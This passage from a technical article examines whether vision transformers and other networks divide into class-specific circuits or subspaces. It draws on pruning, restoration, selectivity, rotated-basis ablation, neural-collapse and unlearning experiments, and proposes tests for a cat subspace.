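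κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a circuit agrees with its model on 90% of pictures and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.8. For each class, Zhang finds the lowest κ among the models compared, then removes units from the other circuits, lowest mask logits first, until their κ falls to that level. For the American alligator, the intact model's circuit had a κ of 0.72, and the lowest κ among the pruned models' circuits was 0.68. Trimming to match reduced the intact model's circuit from 16.7% to 15.8% of the units.

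The average target was 0.69, which corresponds to about 85% agreement when half of the pictures show the class. At that level, the average class circuit in the intact DeiT-III contains 15.0% of the units, or about 11,100. These circuits only approximate the model, since their outputs differ from the model's on roughly one picture in seven.

About 2.66% of all units belong to at least 90 of the 100 circuits, and Zhang calls these units the shared core. To find how large a core chance would produce, Zhang built random circuits with the same number of units at each location in each block. Their core contained 0.19% of all units, so the real core is about 14 times as large. The random core isn't empty because some locations have few units and the circuits keep most of them.

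These percentages depend on how the search is run. Average circuit size ranged from 7.5% to 20.6% across three settings of λ. In most of the classes Zhang checked, a mask trained with a higher λ matched a trimmed circuit's fidelity with about half as many units, so 15.0% overstates how many units are needed. The core's size was 1.09% when the search processed all the pictures of the class before any others, but 11.9% in an earlier setup where the masked model had to choose among all 1,000 labels. A circuit for that harder task must also keep whatever the model needs to recognise the other classes.

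### Pruning separates the weights but not the circuits

Zhang pruned DeiT-III using either magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, or Wanda, which scores weights by both their size and how active their inputs are. The pruned models then recovered some accuracy through fine-tuning on labels or through distillation, which trains them to imitate the original model. Fine-tuning could change the circuits by itself, so Zhang also fine-tuned the unpruned model.

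Zhang measured clustering in the weights by dividing each block's MLP into 12 groups and computing the n-cut, as Filan and colleagues had done for other networks. The "modularity gap" is the average n-cut of shuffled copies of the weights minus the n-cut of the real weights, so a larger gap means more clearly separated groups. The table compares the intact model with those Zhang pruned with Wanda and fine-tuned on labels.

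| Model | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Units in a circuit | Units in the core | Core ÷ circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0% | 2.66% | 0.177 |
| 70% of weights removed | 80.4% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 2.90% | 0.184 |
| 90% of weights removed | 61.5% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 3.11% | 0.197 |

The intact model's gap shows that ordinary training produced somewhat cleaner groups than chance, which extends Filan and colleagues' finding to a vision transformer. The effect is small, since a random split into 12 groups scores about 11. It is also weakest near the output, where a division by class is most plausible. The gap was 0.45 in each of the first three blocks and 0.12 in the last.

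Pruning to 70% doubled the gap, but the circuits grew. They were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than in the intact model in the four models pruned with Wanda, and 2.12 points larger with magnitude pruning. Fine-tuning alone added 0.24 points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. The core didn't shrink relative to circuit size either, and at 90% sparsity it was about 11% larger by that measure.

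Circuits in the pruned models contain about a third or a ninth as many weights as those in the intact model, depending on the level of pruning, but only because the pruned models have fewer weights overall. A circuit uses 22.8% of the intact model's weights, and 24.2% or 24.9% of the weights that remain after pruning.

The slight growth in circuits might partly come from the method, because replacing activations with averages harms pruned models more than intact ones. When Zhang did this to a random 10% of units, the intact model kept 76% of its accuracy, while the model pruned to 70% with Wanda and fine-tuned on labels kept 50%. Zhang also tried replacing the removed activations with activations from other pictures. The circuits of a distilled model pruned to 70% were still larger than the intact model's, but those of a distilled model pruned to 90% were no longer clearly larger. Zhang found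 no clear decrease in circuit size in any of these checks.

Neither pruning method accounts for which classes a weight serves, so there was little reason to expect pruning to reorganise the model by class. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights from the start might do so, because the computation could then develop around the missing connections. Training the same vision transformer this way would test the idea.

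### Does a class depend on its circuit?

A mask search can assemble a working circuit from parts that the model doesn't normally use, so Zhang's restoration test gives better evidence of what the model does. Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70% without any recovery, which lowered average accuracy on the 100 classes to 70%. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the pruned weights that connect two units in that class's circuit and measured how much of the lost log-probability came back.

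After Wanda pruning, restoring the weights in each class's own circuit undid 93% of the total damage and raised average accuracy to 84%. After magnitude pruning, it undid 81%. The restored weights made up only about 4% of the weights in the blocks' linear layers. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits undid at most 42% of the damage, and restoring that number from random sets of units undid at most 22%.

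Wanda pruning harmed performance most on the American alligator class. Accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights in the class's own circuit returned it to 92%. By the stricter measure of log-probability, restoring that circuit undid 79% of the damage, compared with 28% for other classes' circuits.

A circuit might have an advantage if its weights were more important in general or lay in more important layers, so Zhang compared them with weights outside the circuit, matched for layer and for the pruning method's score. With equal numbers of weights, those inside the circuit undid 94% of the damage from Wanda and those outside undid 8%. The weights inside undid more of the damage in all 100 classes. The best method that ranked weights by their importance to the class undid about 65%. In DeiT-B, an older model, the class's own circuit undid 80%, compared with at most 37% for other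 classes' circuits.

This is strong evidence that the masks found weights that matter to their classes, because the search never used the pruned model or the restoration results. But it doesn't show that the weights matter only to those classes. In a repeat of the test, restoring one class's circuit also raised accuracy on other classes, by an average of 4.1 points after Wanda pruning and 8.7 points after magnitude pruning. Zhang doesn't ablate a class's circuit in the intact model, the usual test of whether the damage is limited to that class.

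### One class, similar classes or every class?

Zhang's circuits are too large for each class to have its own units. If each of 100 circuits contains 15% of the model's units, the average unit belongs to 15 circuits. If the circuits were half that size, the average unit would still belong to more than seven, and that counts only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Few units serve nearly every class, however. The core is about 18% the size of an average circuit, so most of a circuit consists of units that many classes use but many others don't. This resembles the shared toy network, in which every hidden unit was on for two classes but each class had its own combination. The restoration results also fit this account, because another class's circuit helps somewhat, but much less than the class's own.

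Similarity between classes explains some of the sharing. In the intact DeiT-III, the average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.023 higher for two classes in the same group than for two in different groups, a small but statistically clear difference. Zhang's groups are broad, with tabby cats and killer whales both under mammals, so the comparison may miss closer relationships like the one Żukowska and colleagues found between two breeds of corgi.

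Some of the apparent difference between classes must also come from the search. In Zhang's study, pairs of circuits extracted for the same class had an average Jaccard index of only 0.65, so around a fifth of the units in one circuit were missing from the other. A unit found in the cat circuit but not the dog circuit may therefore also be missing from a second cat circuit.

Ordinary vision transformers therefore seem to contain class-specific combinations of units, although other classes also use most of the individual units. To test how specific these circuits are, researchers could extract several for each class and find the units that appear in every cat circuit and no dog circuit. They could then ablate those units in the intact model, compare how much this impairs recognition of cats and dogs, and repeat the test with the two classes swapped.

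## Are single neurons the right units to divide?

Masks and clusters can only divide a network by keeping, removing or grouping whole neurons. But two functions can use exactly the same neurons and still be separable, as in the earlier example, where the two hidden neurons computed a + b and a − b.

### Two functions on the same two neurons

Suppose a layer has two hidden units and must pass on two numbers: c, the evidence for a cat, and d, the evidence for a dog. Instead of giving each number its own unit, the network rotates the pair by 45 degrees:

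h₁ = (c − d)/√2 and h₂ = (c + d)/√2.

A cat picture (c = 1, d = 0) gives activations of about 0.71 and 0.71, and a dog picture gives −0.71 and 0.71. Both units are equally active for both animals. The next layer can still recover the two numbers exactly:

c = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and d = (h₂ − h₁)/√2.

To ablate the cat direction, a program converts the activations back to c and d, sets c to zero and rotates the result into activations again. The table compares this with zeroing a unit.

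| What the program removes | Cat picture: c and d | Dog picture: c and d |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Unit 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0.5 and −0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Cat direction | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Dog direction | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Zeroing either unit disturbs both animals equally, so no mask over these units could reveal a division. Removing one direction at a time gives a perfect double dissociation, in which each removal disturbs one animal and leaves the other unchanged.

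A rotation works here because the two directions are at right angles. Suppose instead that a cat gives (1, 0) and a dog gives (0.6, 0.8), which are about 53 degrees apart. A rotation can line up one axis with the cat direction, but the second axis won't line up with the dog direction. Zeroing the second axis turns the dog into (0.6, 0), so the next layer receives a weaker version of the cat's activation. A more general linear map, which can also stretch and skew, gives each animal its own axis: c = h₁ − 0.75h₂ and d = 1.25h₂.

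In a layer with 384 numbers, there is always a linear map that gives each of up to 384 directions its own axis, as long as none of them is a linear combination of the others. Finding such a map is therefore weak evidence that the network treats the functions separately.

### The dispute over class-selective neurons

Researchers first argued about whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* scores each unit by

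selectivity = (m − r)/(m + r),

where m is its average activation on the class that activates it most and r is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. Selectivity hardly predicted how much damage ablating a unit would do. The rank correlation was 0.095 in networks trained on MNIST and −0.428 in networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the more selective kernels tended to matter less.

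Those figures describe overall performance, which can hide damage to a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single kernels from AlexNet, a convolutional network they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Removing a kernel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. The kernel was specialised for beds rather than for one class of place.

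Zhou and colleagues also rotated a layer's activations at random and removed one of the new axes. Removing one of the original kernels usually did more damage to some particular class than removing a random axis did, so the network's own units are not arbitrary axes. But a random direction is a weak baseline, and the experiment doesn't compare the kernels with the best direction for each class.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need selective units by adding average selectivity to the training loss. In ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, discouraging selectivity reduced it from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a smaller network on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried, and in ResNet18 the strongest pressure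 reduced it to about 25%. MwT and MODA lowered accuracy much less, so the loss of accuracy may depend on how the training loss rewards separation.

A network could satisfy such a loss by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units, as in the cat and dog example. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum fell too, so training had reduced selectivity itself, in addition to any it moved into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed almost the same. Classes apparently keep their own directions near the output even when training discourages class-selective units.

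### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues turn the difference between neurons and directions into a test. They apply a matrix Q to a layer's activations h and split the result, z = Qh, into one block for function A, one for function B and a remainder. The kind of matrix sets the level:

- **Unit-level modularity:** Q only reorders the neurons, so each function needs its own neurons.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** Q is a rotation, so each function needs its own directions, at right angles to those of the other.
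- **Linear modularity:** Q is any invertible linear map, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions.

Their ablation experiments use recurrent networks with 256 units. They fit Q so that a linear readout can perform task A from block A and task B from block B. Then they run the original network on new trials. At every time step, they transform its state, zero one block, transform it back and let the network continue.

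They score the result with a double dissociation index:

index = smaller targeted loss − larger collateral loss,

or zero if this is negative. The targeted loss is the drop in accuracy on the task whose block they remove, and the collateral loss is the drop on the other task.

In one experiment, networks saw moving coloured dots and reported either their motion or their colour, depending on a cue. Intact networks were 87.2% accurate on both tasks, and guessing would give 50%. A linear map divided each network's state into a motion block and a colour block. Removing the motion block lowered motion accuracy to 50.8% and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Removing the colour block lowered colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. Subtracting the larger loss on the other task (3.6 points) from the smaller loss on the targeted task (31.4 points) gives an index of about 0.28. Dividing the neurons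 or rotating the state instead gave an index of almost zero.

In the same networks, linear regression found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion well (R² of 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point. Being able to decode information from a direction therefore doesn't show that the network's accuracy depends on that direction.

In another experiment, Saha and colleagues trained networks on 11 tasks at once, using softplus (a smooth relative of ReLU) in one version and tanh in the other. They compared two unrelated tasks: pointing away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli.

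| Level | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better assignment of neurons raised the tanh figure only to 0.08. So the softplus network divides fairly well by neuron, while the tanh network divides only by direction. In the softplus column, the linear map scores worse than the rotation. Every rotation is a linear map, so the search must have missed the best linear map.

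The activation function may explain the contrast. In the two-unit example, ReLU would turn the dog's activations of −0.71 and 0.71 into 0 and 0.71, which the next layer would decode as half cat and half dog. Tanh would turn them into −0.61 and 0.61, which still contain no evidence for a cat. ReLU-like activations damage this rotated code while tanh leaves it almost intact, so training may favour lining functions up with neurons in networks that use ReLU-like activations.

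If so, the right unit depends on the part of a vision transformer. The MLP's hidden units pass through a nonlinear function one at a time, so they are reasonable units to test. Rotating the queries and keys in the same way leaves every attention weight unchanged, so their individual dimensions have no special role. Apart from complications with LayerNorm, the same is true of the residual stream's dimensions. NeMo masks many of these dimensions, and its loss may align classes with them during training, but there is little reason to expect this alignment in a frozen transformer trained without that loss.

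### Content and style in vision models

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces for content and artistic style in pretrained vision models. They rendered 800 photographs in 800 painting styles. They then trained Q on the next-to-last layer to place versions of the same photograph close together in the content block, and different photographs in the same style close together in the style block.

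The test used 100 new photographs in 100 new styles. For each picture, it counted how many of the 99 nearest neighbours in each block shared the picture's style. The style ratio is the average share of same-style neighbours in the style block divided by the average share in the content block. The content ratio is the average share of same-content neighbours in the content block divided by the average share in the style block. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The table gives the results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows.

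| Level | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Linear map | 16.08 | 5.26 |

Ordinary vision transformers and several convolutional networks gave similar patterns, but in ResNets all the ratios stayed close to 1.

These results come from retrieval rather than ablation, so they show what information a map can extract, but not whether the model depends on it. Retrieval is also sensitive to how much a map stretches each direction. If style varies by 0.01 along one direction and content varies by 1 along another, stretching the style direction a thousandfold makes style dominate the distances. Some of the learned maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content block and checking whether the model loses the ability to recognise objects but can still judge texture.

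Content and style aren't classes, either, since two photographs of different cats have different content in this experiment. Finding separate subspaces for content and style is little evidence for or against separate subspaces for cats and dogs within the content.

### What did the controls rule out?

The freer levels do better partly because each level includes the ones before it. In the 11-task networks, the search for a rotation also starts from a division of the neurons, the search for a linear map starts from a rotation, and the program keeps the best version it finds. A freer level is therefore expected to do at least as well, so only the size of the gain is informative.

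Several controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone produced the dissociations. For each of ten motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues made 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching as the learned one. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps in that test. Maps fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.01. With shuffled content and style labels, the ratios for Swin-Base fell to about 1.

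The method also fails to separate closely related tasks, as it should. When two tasks differed only by a delay, the index never exceeded 0.05, even with the most favourable settings. With pictures of digits in 100 styles, the method separated content from style but couldn't separate content from the digit's category, which the content determines.

But random maps are a weak baseline for an optimised one, for the same reason that random masks are. The search would also fail on shuffled labels in an untrained network, so that control can't show whether training created the separation. The controls don't include the same search on untrained vision models. A random network might already keep style and content fairly separate, because style affects colours and brushwork, and content affects where things are.

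The ablations are stronger evidence, because the original network has to produce the answers with its own weights. But each task in the 11-task networks has its own cue input, so a block might contain mainly the trace of that cue. Removing the block would then harm one task even if the rest of the computation were shared. Liu and colleagues' underwater network raised a similar problem. Removing only the directions that the cues feed into would test whether this explains the 11-task result. This is less of a concern for the motion-and-colour result, because a single input carries both cues with opposite signs, and removing the direction that best predicted the cue had almost no effect.

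### Classes get their own directions anyway

For classes, the baseline has to be higher still, because training on labels creates a direction for each class near the output. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven datasets, well past the point where they made almost no errors on the training pictures. In the last layer before the output head, they found a pattern that they call neural collapse:

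- The activations for pictures of one class converge on their average.
- Measured from the average of all classes, the class averages become equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1).
- The output weights for each class point in the same direction as its average.
- The network therefore chooses the class with the nearest average.

With three classes, the averages form a triangle, such as (1, 0) for cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for dog and (−0.5, −0.87) for ship. A cat picture gives logits of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Removing the cat direction sets the first coordinate to zero, so all three logits for a cat picture become zero and no class is favored. A dog picture then gives 0, 0.75 and −0.75, so it is still classified correctly. With ten classes, removing the cat direction would lower the dog logit for a dog picture only from 1 to about 0.99.

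A fully collapsed classifier would thus pass a double dissociation test for every pair of classes, whatever the earlier layers do. It could pass without class-selective neurons, because the definition of collapse still holds if the whole arrangement is rotated. We should therefore expect the last layer to have class directions without class-selective neurons.

But the directions aren't independent. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) notes that the collapsed features of C classes lie in a space of only C − 1 dimensions. In the example, the dog and ship directions add up to the exact opposite of the cat direction, so even a linear map can't give all three classes their own axis.

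Real networks approach this pattern to different degrees. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, 2023) found some collapse in most hidden layers, generally increasing with depth. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that the collapse measures improve sharply in the final layers of a ViT-Base model. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a small vision transformer trained on MNIST met only a relaxed criterion. Collapse on training images may not carry over to new ones, as *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows with a ResNet18. The baseline should therefore be measured in each layer of the network being studied, not taken from the ideal geometry.

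### What would a class subspace have to show?

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained network forget something, shows that a change to the output head alone can make a network appear to have lost a class. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, applied several unlearning methods to classifiers. They froze each resulting network and trained a linear probe, a new output layer, on pictures of all the classes. Often the network never predicted the forgotten class, but the probe still recognised it. Changing only the original output head made networks "forget" about as well as changing all the weights.

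Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, come closer to removing a class subspace. For each layer, they find the main directions in the activations for the unwanted class and for the other classes. They then change the layer's weights W to

W′ = W(I − P)ᵀ, with P = P_f(I − P_r),

where P_f projects onto the unwanted class's directions and P_r onto those of the others, both weighted by importance. This removes what the unwanted class doesn't share. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, accuracy on the removed class fell from 80.6% to 0.2%, averaged over ten classes removed one at a time. Accuracy on the other classes fell only from 80.0% to 78.5%.

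This is weaker evidence for class subspaces than it appears, because the method edits every linear layer, including the head. Kodge and colleagues also chose its settings to combine low accuracy on the removed class with high accuracy on the rest, so they selected for the dissociation itself. Their layer-by-layer tests on VGG11 are more informative. The late layers changed most, but the network kept more of its accuracy on the removed class when the earlier layers were left unedited.

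Gao and colleagues included this method in their comparison. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 after the removal of one CIFAR-10 class.

| Network | Accuracy on the removed class | Accuracy of a new linear probe on that class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained with random labels for the class | 0% | 92.5% |
| Kodge and colleagues' method | 0% | 61.8% |
| Trained from scratch without the class | 0% | 77.4% |

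The last row matters most because it shows that features learned for nine classes can be used to recognise a tenth that the network never trained on. A probe may therefore still recognise cats after an ablation even if no cat-specific part of the network survived. Compared with that row, random labels left the class almost intact below the head, while Kodge and colleagues' method made the class harder to recognise than if the network had never seen it. The method worked less well on three classes at once, which the network still recognised 57.4% of the time.

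Forgetting can be equally shallow in vision transformers. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports that after one unlearning method was applied to a ViT-B/16, linear probes still recognised 76% to 96% of pictures of the removed class, depending on the class.

A convincing test for a cat subspace would start with an ordinarily trained transformer and leave its output head unchanged. Researchers would remove the cat subspace from an earlier block, separately remove a dog subspace, and look for a double dissociation on new pictures. Removing the cat subspace should damage cat recognition more than removing the difference between the average cat activation and the overall average in the same block, and more than removing equally large subspaces found for other classes. Researchers would then train a new output head with the cat subspace still removed. If this head recognises cats no better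 than a new head on a transformer trained without cats, the subspace held what training on cats had added.
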